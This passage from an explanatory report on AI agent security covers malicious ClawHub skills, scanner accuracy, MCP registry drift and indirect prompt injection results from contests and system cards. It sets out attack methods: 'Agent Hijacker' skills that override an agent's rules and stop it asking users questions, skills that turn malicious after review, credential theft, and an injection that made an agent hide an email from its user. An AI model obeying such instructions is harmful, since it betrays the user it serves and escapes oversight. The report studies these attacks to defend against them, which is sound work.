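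The remaining two contained no malware. One, money-radar, compared banks and brokerages and always recommended them through affiliate links. Its publisher could change the list of products after installation. The other, letssendit, got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. The operator could then buy the token cheaply and sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

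Money-radar is hard to classify because many legitimate comparison websites also earn their money from affiliate links. Visitors to those websites can see who runs them, whereas money-radar's users get the publisher's choice of bank as advice from their own agent. There is nothing for a malware scanner to detect, since the skill's stated purpose is to fetch a list of products and recommend one.

Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

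In July, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company ESET had identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. In August, the security company Zenity described cloned skills that later turned malicious, including one family with 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis.

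It is hard to tell from these reports whether ClawHub became more dangerous, because the registry grew over the same period from a few thousand skills in early February to the 85,130 that Yang and colleagues crawled. If all 575 skills in the Acronis report had been on ClawHub at once, they would have made up about 0.7% of that total. Download counts are also unreliable evidence, because publishers can inflate them.

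### What the percentages measure

The published figures differ in which skills the researchers looked at and in what it took for a skill to count.

| Source | Skills or cases examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registries' own scanners, reported by Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills on ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, early 2026 | A scanner raised a flag | 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% |
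| Koi Security | 2,857 skills on ClawHub, early 2026 | Koi judged the skill malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub, February 2026 | A detector raised a critical flag | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 skills | A person confirmed a malicious payload | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | The skill misbehaved when run, and two reviewers judged it malicious | 157 (0.16%) |
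| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 cases that two scanners had already flagged, none from ClawHub | The case still looked suspicious next to the rest of its repository | 15 (0.52%) |

The highest figures are the shares of skills that scanners flag, and they depend heavily on the scanner. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills (31%), but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner. All five agreed on just 33 skills, about 0.1% of the collection.

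Alarm rates are even higher when counted by repository. On Skills.sh, 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill, rising to 61% among those with more than 1,000 installations. Holzbauer and colleagues attribute this to repositories that hold many skills, which have more chances to trigger a scanner. Popular skills themselves were flagged slightly less often than average.

The Snyk team's count of 76 malicious skills is more reliable because a person checked each case. It is a minimum, since the team did not have time to review everything its detectors flagged, but it includes copies of the same skill under different names. All 76 set off a critical alarm, so at least 14% of the 534 critical alarms were right. That is a good rate for an automated detector, but Snyk scanned ClawHub during an attack, which probably raised it.

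Liu and colleagues searched a much larger collection, all 98,380 skills, for 14 suspicious patterns, with a language model to help read the prose, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside address. Two researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

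This figure is a minimum too. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The researchers also rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would add about 80 skills if the rate held across all the candidates. A further 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test, and the researchers did not establish how many of those were malicious. If all such skills were malicious, which seems very unlikely, the share of malicious skills would be about 4% instead of 0.16%.

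Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether flagged skills made sense in the context of their repositories. For example, a skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself but normal in a password manager's repository. They randomly sampled 3,000 cases that both a Cisco scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged, and were able to copy the repositories for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each skill with the description and some of the code in its repository, and only 15 cases still looked suspicious.

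The resulting 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. The abstract is easy to misread because it gives the figure without that denominator, soon after the total of 238,180 skills. The figure excludes malicious skills that the scanners missed. It also excludes skills from ClawHub, which the researchers left out because those skills had no GitHub repository to compare with.

The study is fairly convincing evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but its 0.52% figure is probably too precise. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can write an innocent-looking repository around a malicious skill. They had two people check a random sample of 20 flagged repositories, and both judged all 18 that were still online harmless. If 15% of the flagged repositories were harmful, a sample of 18 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty.

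The studies' findings differ less than their headline figures do. On large indexes of public GitHub skills in January 2026, researchers confirmed about one or two skills in a thousand as malicious, and the true share was probably somewhat higher. On ClawHub a few weeks later, the share was between 2% and 17%, depending on who counted and how. The figures of 23% and 46.8% measure how often scanners flag skills, so they don't belong in estimates of how many skills are malicious.

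These rates imply very different risks for a chain. A user who picks four skills at random from a registry where 0.16% are malicious has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. At Koi's rate of 11.9%, the chance is about 40%. Real users don't pick at random, and the Snyk team found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. Still, a long chain of obscure skills is riskier than a short chain of well-known ones.

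### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, which is close to the rate that Liu and colleagues found. A scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

- It catches 0.95 × 160 = 152 malicious skills.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 99,840 = 4,992 harmless skills.
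- It raises 152 + 4,992 = 5,144 alarms, of which about 3% are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of malicious skills, *r* the share of them that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same scanner would have done far better on ClawHub in early February, when 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. It would have caught 324 of them and wrongly flagged 126 harmless skills, so 72% of its alarms would have been right. Users may therefore come to trust a scanner during an attack and find it a nuisance after the registry is cleaned up, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

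For half of the alarms to be right at the lower rate, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of harmless skills. Showing that a scanner is this accurate takes a large test. Snyk's critical detectors raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh, but a detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless skills would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. In a registry of 100,000 skills, that detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms. Popular skills may also be easier to judge than obscure ones.

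A registry can run a cheap scanner first, then a more careful check on whatever it flags. The repository comparison by Holzbauer and colleagues cost about one US cent per case, so running it on all 5,144 alarms would cost around 50 dollars. The comparison would help most with legitimate security tools and other skills that look dangerous out of context. It can't help with a skill that has no repository, and it can't catch the eight malicious skills that the first scanner missed.

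### Data thieves and agent hijackers

The 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed fall mostly into two groups. "Data Thieves" fetch and run outside code, usually to collect passwords and keys and send them to the attacker. "Agent Hijackers" contain instructions to override the agent's rules or the user's wishes. One was presented as a tool for making AI more truthful. Another barred the agent from asking the user questions, so the user had no chance to object.

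There were 110 Data Thieves, 16 Agent Hijackers and 8 skills that used both methods. If the methods had been unrelated, about 18 skills would have used both. The researchers conclude that attackers follow two separate strategies, which need different defences. A program that monitors code can catch a Data Thief but will probably miss a Hijacker, because detecting one requires reading and understanding its instructions.

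Both defences are needed because of how the attacks work, but the evidence for two separate strategies is weaker than it appears. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from one template, each imitating a different well-known brand, and at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves came from that publisher. Much of the apparent split could therefore reflect one attacker's habits.

Of the malicious skills, 73% had an ability that a user could not have guessed from the public description. The most common was a connection to an undocumented address. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a skill's description with its actual behavior. The math-calculator skill would clearly fail this test, since arithmetic doesn't require a connection to an outside computer, but money-radar might well pass.

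### Testing the detectors

Until 2026, nobody had a large public set of skills known to be malicious, so each company tested its detector on its own samples. Guo and colleagues then built MalSkillBench, which contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from real registries. Because these were so alike, the researchers added 3,214 generated by a program, each of which did harm when an agent ran it in a sandbox. The other 27 came from existing test samples.

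In a test of 12 detectors, the best one designed for skills reached an F1 score of 88.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malicious skills that a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are right. This detector caught 98.4% of the attacks that worked through code but did far worse on attacks through prose. In the sandbox, however, only 75.8% of the generated prose attacks did what they were meant to, compared with 94.5% of the code attacks.

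Security tools designed for related problems worked poorly on skills. Scanners for ordinary software packages missed malicious content in the instructions, and defences against prompt injection missed it in the code. The tool with the most false alarms flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills, which makes it useless as a filter.

VirusTotal ranked first when Guo and colleagues used only real-world samples, but near the bottom on the full benchmark, where the share of malicious skills it caught was 66 percentage points lower. The real-world samples came mostly from one campaign, so a detector that recognised that campaign would score well. VirusTotal was therefore useful protection for ClawHub users in February 2026, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker who tries something new.

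The full benchmark has the opposite weakness, because most of its malicious skills were generated by a program and real attackers may never use some of those methods. About half of its skills are malicious, compared with perhaps one in several hundred on a real registry. As the arithmetic above shows, a detector with an F1 score of 88.6% on MalSkillBench would have a much lower score on a registry.

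In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA released a dataset of 67,453 skills from the ClawHub registry. It includes the registry's final verdicts and the evidence from VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and an NVIDIA scanner. Researchers can use it to study where scanners disagree, but it can't show which scanner is right because the verdicts come from scanners. The team did not set out to estimate how many skills are malicious.

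VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. Hidden instructions are a problem for users as well as registries, because even someone who carefully inspects a skill before installing it, as the Snyk team advises, may not see everything the agent will read. Submitted skills are not a random sample of any registry, so the malicious share would not be a good estimate for ClawHub.

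### Removing malicious skills

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills they had labeled malicious, and the registries removed 147 of them (93.6%) within 30 days. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation that their labels were right. The removals are some evidence of that, but a registry has little reason to defend an unknown publisher whom security researchers have accused.

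A high removal rate is also a poor measure of how many people the skills harmed first. Some of the skills could have been online for up to three months before the reports. Taking down a listing does not uninstall the skill from people's computers or change the passwords it has stolen. When Snyk published its report in February, 8 of its 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available on ClawHub.

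### Abandoned repositories

An attacker may be able to take over an existing skill's listing instead of publishing a new skill. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly point to files on GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. When a GitHub user changes their account name, someone else can sometimes register the old name and create a repository at the old address. The registry's listing then leads to that person's files, under the original skill's name and reputation.

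Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories, containing 121 skills, that someone could hijack by registering the repository's account name. Five of them, with 77 skills, were on Skills.sh, and the other two were on SkillsDirectory. Those 77 skills had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. There may be more vulnerable repositories, because the researchers had to register each account name by hand and so checked only repositories with at least five stars. They did not report any hijacking, and they have kept the account names so that nobody else can take them.

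ClawHub avoids this problem because it stores and distributes the files itself. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the other two registries do the same. A stored copy would also keep a skill available after its author deletes the repository, which happens often. When the researchers followed the registries' links, 21,800 skills were no longer at their listed locations.

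## Components that change after they have been approved

A review covers a component as it was on the day of the review. The agent may use it months later, and by then the publisher may have changed it. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Let C(t) be everything that makes up a component at time t, including whatever it downloads while it works. An approval given at time t₀ covers a use at time t₁ only if

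C(t₁) = C(t₀)

Most checks look at only part of C, usually the files in the package, and they look once.

The components of the weekly price report could change after approval in four ways. The author of the page-reading skill might release a new version because a competitor redesigned its shop, which is an honest update that the owner wants. The publisher of the mail tool might move it to a different server or rewrite its description without changing its name or identifiers, which is silent drift. The publisher might also turn hostile and add a function that copies every report to an outside address. Finally, the page-reading skill might tell the agent to fetch its latest instructions from a web page, as Moltbook's skill did, and someone could later rewrite that page.

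These cases overlap because silent drift is defined only by what the user can see, whatever the publisher's motive. A company moving to a cheaper host and a thief diverting the shop's mail can look the same from the owner's computer.

### A census of the MCP registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often components change in the public MCP registry, which keeps a record of each version a publisher releases. The August 2026 snapshot held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, none older than September 2025. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changes to their description, their packages or the network addresses where they accept requests, and 40.6% had at least one such change made silently.

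| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Added a package | 991 | 11.1% |
| Added a remote address | 924 | 10.4% |
| Removed a package | 840 | 9.4% |
| Removed a remote address | 586 | 6.6% |
| Moved a remote address to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had rewritten their descriptions, and some of those publishers were probably just fixing a typo.

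The 370 servers that moved to another host are more concerning. An agent that looks up such a server by name will send its requests, and any account key included in them, to a different computer. Kraishan does not claim these moves were hostile and writes that "most are surely routine migrations", but neither the registry nor the user's agent can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

Among the servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. That may be true for people who install a server on its first day, but someone who installs it three months later gets the corrected version.

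The registry also doesn't record the changes that matter most to an agent, which are changes to tool definitions (names, descriptions and parameters). The registry's format has no field for these definitions, so none of the 72,606 version records includes them, and a publisher can rewrite a tool's description without leaving a trace in the registry. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code, but only as they stood at the time of the census, so the drift figures leave out changes to tool definitions.

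### Weaknesses and popularity

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses, using 31 text patterns. Like the skill scanners, this one raised many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 alarms by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness, and found that 56% were right. Accuracy ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for code that might let an outsider run commands. Kraishan then corrected the figure for each kind:

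corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × share of checked alarms that were right

The scanner flagged 1,373 servers (9.57%) for being open to the network without proper access control. Kraishan checked 42 of the alarms and found 30 correct, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%. The share of servers with any serious weakness falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions, though it would have missed disguised ones.

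The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the weaknesses that the scanner missed, so Kraishan treats the results as lower bounds. The true figures may be much higher. Kraishan found real problems in 2 of 120 files that the scanner had not flagged. If those 120 files were typical, about 4,000 of the 248,817 files scanned would contain a missed problem, compared with 4,719 findings in total. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two files with problems.

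Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that the drift and the findings may both be signs of careless development. Project size, which this comparison did not adjust for, could also explain part of the link, since larger projects may release more updates and give the scanner more code to search.

Popularity was a poor guide to safety. The rank correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings was 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Kraishan compared servers of similar size and age, the odds of a serious finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers also tend to have more code, and more code means more findings.

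Kraishan also reports that serious findings peaked in the second-lowest tenth of servers ranked by stars, and suggests that these servers were visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. This explanation doesn't work because servers in the two lowest tenths were equally unpopular. The 7,156 servers with no stars more than fill both tenths.

### A test skill, cloned skills and a mail server

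In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill that offered to build landing pages for brands. The package contained no malicious code. It directed the agent to an address that AIR owned for a design tool's setup instructions, and at first this address led to the tool's real documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR.

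AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, based on the addresses it received. Nobody has independently confirmed the number, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. The evidence for the method is better, since Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's path through GitHub and found its file still available three months later. The experiment also shows that stars can be a poor guide to a skill's safety, because AIR got the skill accepted into a collection that already had about 36,000 of them.

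Attackers on Skills.sh, Vercel's registry, waited in the same way but changed the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes imitations of skills for Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools. The Paperclip imitations gathered installs while clean, until the attackers made them malicious on 11 July 2026. By 2 August they had more than 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the campaign's instructions had agents collect login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens and send them to the attackers.

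The 1.7 million figure counts downloads rather than victims. Zenity itself warns that it doesn't count unique users, and one person or automated system can download the same skill many times. The figure also includes downloads from before 11 July, which became dangerous only if someone updated them. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but users had to delete installed copies themselves. Zenity, which sells security for agents, also reported a different malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs. Zenity (2026) says that skill went undetected for several months and became one of the 150 most popular on the registry that hosted it.

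The mail server is an older case, from September 2025. An npm package called postmark-mcp gave agents access to Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Earlier versions worked as promised, but Koi, a security company, discovered that version 1.0.16 had a new line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The agent still received the usual confirmation that each email had gone out, so it had no sign of a problem. OSV's public malware record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

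Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day, but admitted that it was guessing. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, but a download count doesn't measure how many people used the server or how much mail they sent.

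Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but this developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so he may well have planned the theft from the start. Postmark says that the package was an impersonation and that the company had never published its own MCP server on npm. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package without replying.

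### Pinning, signing and fresh approval

Pinning means fixing an installation to one exact reviewed version. Jia and colleagues found that most skills have no version number, so version numbers often can't be used to pin them. A stronger pin uses a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. A lock file records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package in an installation, including transitive dependencies. A publisher can also sign each version, and a user's agent can ask for approval again whenever something changes.

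Each of these remedies stops some changes and misses others:

| What happens | Pin or lock file | Publisher's signature | Fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update | Delays it until the owner moves the pin | Valid | The owner has to judge a harmless change |
| Silent drift | Freezes local files, but not code on a remote server | Valid if the publisher signed the change | Works for whatever the agent compares |
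| Publisher turns hostile | Protects if the pinned version was clean | Valid | Works if the owner spots the harm |
| Someone rewrites a page that the skill fetches | No protection, since the skill is unchanged | Valid | Not triggered unless the agent also tracks the page |

Signing a component, like signing an agent card, doesn't protect users from a malicious publisher, but it does help against an outsider who takes over the repository without the publisher's key. In the postmark-mcp case, the developer could have signed the malicious version himself. Users would have had no official npm version to compare signatures with, because Postmark had not published its MCP server there.

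Pinning an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have protected its users, as would pinning the Paperclip skills before 11 July. Anyone who pinned the skills after that date would have kept the malicious version until they removed it.

A pin on the owner's computer can't stop code that runs elsewhere from changing, and 35.9% of the version records in Kraishan's census list a remote address. Kraishan recommends that the user's agent record each server's host and package hashes at first use and warn the user if either changes. He also wants the registry to store tool definitions so that agents can check those for changes. In the price report example, these measures would reveal a change in the mail tool's host or description, but not that its publisher had started keeping copies of the reports on the same server.

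AIR's test skill is harder to guard against. Zenity offers a service that tests skills by running them in a sandbox, as Liu and colleagues did. This can catch harmful instructions that a skill fetches during the test, but AIR's skill would have passed any test run before AIR replaced the page. Publishers can prevent this more reliably by putting the setup instructions inside the package, where a pin covers them. The instructions may then go out of date, which is one reason honest publishers link to a web page instead.

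Asking for approval again is practical only if the agent doesn't ask too often. Kraishan counted 16,627 changes across all versions, and only 441 of them moved a server to another host. He recommends that registries treat such a move as a major release that needs the user's consent again. An owner could probably cope with those requests, but asking about every change would produce nearly forty times as many.

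### When a pin is not checked

Red Hat (2026), in guidance on plugins for Claude Code, warns that updates to some plugins were not pinned to a fixed version or content hash. Someone who reinstalled one of these plugins got whatever was in its repository at that moment, so one malicious change could reach everyone who installed it afterwards.

Some marketplaces pinned plugins to reviewed versions, but in September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw in how coding agents handled those pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports the flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agent requested the pinned version but never checked that the files it installed matched the pin. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

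The missing step was to check the installed code against the pin and stop if they didn't match. Marketplaces could not fully solve the problem because the mismatch arose on the user's computer, after marketplace review. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

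Automatic updates made the flaw more serious. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins by default. An attacker could therefore replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything. AIR writes that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, which refers to agents exposed rather than attacked. An attacker still had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim used, but did not have to be its original publisher. AIR says it showed separately that 925 skills could be hijacked through their repositories.

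### The cost of staying on an old version

A pin blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (Vaughan, 2026) cites Backslash Security's count of twelve security-relevant fixes to Codex in seven weeks, covering versions 0.128.0 to 0.141.0. A team that stayed on a version in the middle of that range would have missed the later fixes. Even a team on 0.141.0 would have lacked the Plugin4Shell fix, which arrived in 0.146.0, so pinning Codex itself could have left its plugin pins unchecked.

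Codex is a large program that runs commands and handles credentials, so it needs more fixes than a small skill does. Pinning the page-reading skill would probably reduce the shop owner's security only slightly, although the skill might stop working when a competitor changes its website. Whether to pin the mail tool is a harder choice, because a flaw in it could expose the whole mailbox.

One compromise is to install updates only after a delay, which gives others time to find problems. A two-week delay would have been enough for postmark-mcp, whose public malware record appeared nine days after the malicious version, but not for the Paperclip skills, which turned malicious 26 days before Zenity announced its findings. At the rate Backslash counted, a user who delayed Codex updates by two weeks would always be three or four security fixes behind. The user could install urgent fixes immediately,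 but an attacker can label a malicious update as an urgent fix.

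## Web pages that carry instructions for agents

Even if the shop owner pinned every component of the price report, the five competitors could still change the web pages that the owner's agent reads every Monday. In an indirect prompt injection, an agent reads instructions in outside content, such as a web page, email, shared document or product review, and follows them as if its user had given them.

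### Injections, jailbreaks and false prices

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its provider's rules, for example by asking for help with a weapon, whereas an indirect injection is an attack on the user. AI companies also test direct prompt injection, in which someone types into the chat to override the developer's instructions. They report results for direct and indirect injection separately, and the results differ a lot.

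A malicious skill and a hostile web page can contain the same sentences, but the agent is supposed to follow only the skill, because its owner installed it. AIR's test skill falls somewhere in between because it sent agents to a web page of setup instructions, which AIR later replaced. An agent that followed the new instructions was still doing what its skill told it to do, so training the model to distrust web pages would only partly help.

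False information on a web page can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. A model that resisted every injection would still copy a competitor's false price into Monday's table. Persuasive text is harder to distinguish from an injection. A review that praises a shop's prices is an opinion that the agent may report, while a sentence telling agents to rank that shop first is an injection, like the one in the malicious agent card that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found.

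### One stream of text

Before each step, the host program assembles one long text from the standing instructions, the owner's request, the skill's instructions and whatever the tools have returned. Markers show where each part begins, but the model reads the markers as part of the same text. It has learned in training to give the parts different weight, and nothing outside the model enforces the difference. If *s* stands for the standing instructions, *u* for the user's request and *w* for the web page, the model draws its next action *a* from a probability distribution

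P(*a* | *s*, *u*, *w*)

The action has to depend on *w*, because otherwise the agent couldn't read a price. Training can make the agent very unlikely to follow an instruction just because it appears in *w*, but it doesn't reduce the probability to zero.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into website forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the comparison is falsely reassuring because language models have no such separation.

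A rule to ignore every instruction on a web page wouldn't work, because shop pages tell visitors to choose a country before prices appear, or to add tax at the checkout, and the page-reading skill has to act on both. Whether the agent should follow such an instruction depends on what its owner wants, which the agent has to infer from a short request that doesn't mention countries or tax.

### One hostile page in the price report

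Suppose one competitor adds a passage meant for agents to its brake pad page. Such text can be invisible to people but readable by an AI (Fortune, 2025). The search agent correctly returns the page because it is the current product page. The page-reading skill downloads it and strips out the layout, so the hidden passage now looks like the rest of the text. The host program then adds the result to the context of the owner's agent, along with the owner's request.

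Every component has worked as designed so far, and the agent must now choose its next action. It might record the price, ignore the passage and go on to the next page. It might also tell the owner about the odd text, which would be the best outcome. Or it might follow the passage's instructions, which could be as modest as leaving this competitor's discounts out of the report or as serious as opening the file of purchase costs. If the agent copies the passage into its message to the analysis agent, a second model must make the same choice with less information about where the text came from.

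### A contest with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security.

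Each of the 41 scenarios stopped a conversation at the point where the agent receives outside content, and the participant wrote part of that content. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program found that the agent had taken a particular harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer hid the attack from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email got the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its inbox summary, which would have looked normal to the user.

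Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were highest for agents that used tools such as mailboxes and shops (4.8%), lower for agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and lowest for coding agents (2.5%). The price report is closest to the tool-using group.

Those rates mostly leave out attacks that worked but that the user could have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those passed the check on the final answer. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts, and for Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of those passed the check. A shop owner who reads the agent's messages carefully might catch some of the rest, but an agent that sends a report automatically every Monday may have done the damage before the owner reads them.

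More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was −0.31, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

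They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Because users of an open platform can each choose a model, a hostile page may fail against most of the agents that read it and still succeed against those running on cheaper models.

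AI companies have since replaced the models in the contest, so its rates are out of date, though the patterns may hold for longer.

### What a small success rate means after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A success rate that looks negligible can still be a security concern when an attack is repeated. At the contest's lowest rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in ten attempts, 39% in a hundred, and 99% in a thousand.

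Real attempts are not independent, though, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never works in the other nineteen. The average rate is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen scenario succeeds is only about 5%. Whenever the rate varies between scenarios, using the average rate in the formula overestimates this chance.

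The contest shows this effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

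VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, 20 attempts without safeguards would have given a 98% chance of success. Some targets therefore resisted all 200 attempts, but an attacker who can try that many times still succeeds more often than not.

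The risk from repetition can also be higher than the formula predicts, because an attacker can learn from failures and a text that has worked once is much more likely than average to work again. For the Claude and GPT models in the contest, at least half of the successful attacks worked again when the researchers reran them on the same model. In the price report, the agent reads the same competitor's page 52 times a year. A passage that fails in the first week will probably keep failing until the competitor rewrites it or the owner switches to another model, but one that succeeds may work again nearly every week.

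### Why a web page is not a contest entry

Dziemian and colleagues gave the attackers more information than an ordinary website owner has. The attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. They could also see the agent's response and try again within minutes. A competitor of the bicycle shop doesn't know whether the shop uses an agent or which files it can open. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

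The average success rates are not a reliable upper bound for a skilled attacker, because they include attempts by beginners, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Participants also had only one message per attempt, whereas a website can serve further pages in response to an agent's clicks.

Attackers are also at less of a disadvantage on an open platform, because anyone can read a public skill's instructions, which may show what the agent looks for on a page and what it does next. A competitor who guessed that the shop used a popular ClawHub skill would know much of what the contest's participants knew.

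### Results for newer models

AI companies now publish their own prompt injection tests in system cards, which describe a model's safety testing. Anthropic says in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 that the largest improvements in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser test scenarios.

OpenAI's published rates are higher. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) covers the results for GPT-5.6, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October figures for GPT-6 Sol.

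| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same benchmark | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same benchmark | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
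| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's tests | 2.94–3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | 2.87% | Cross |

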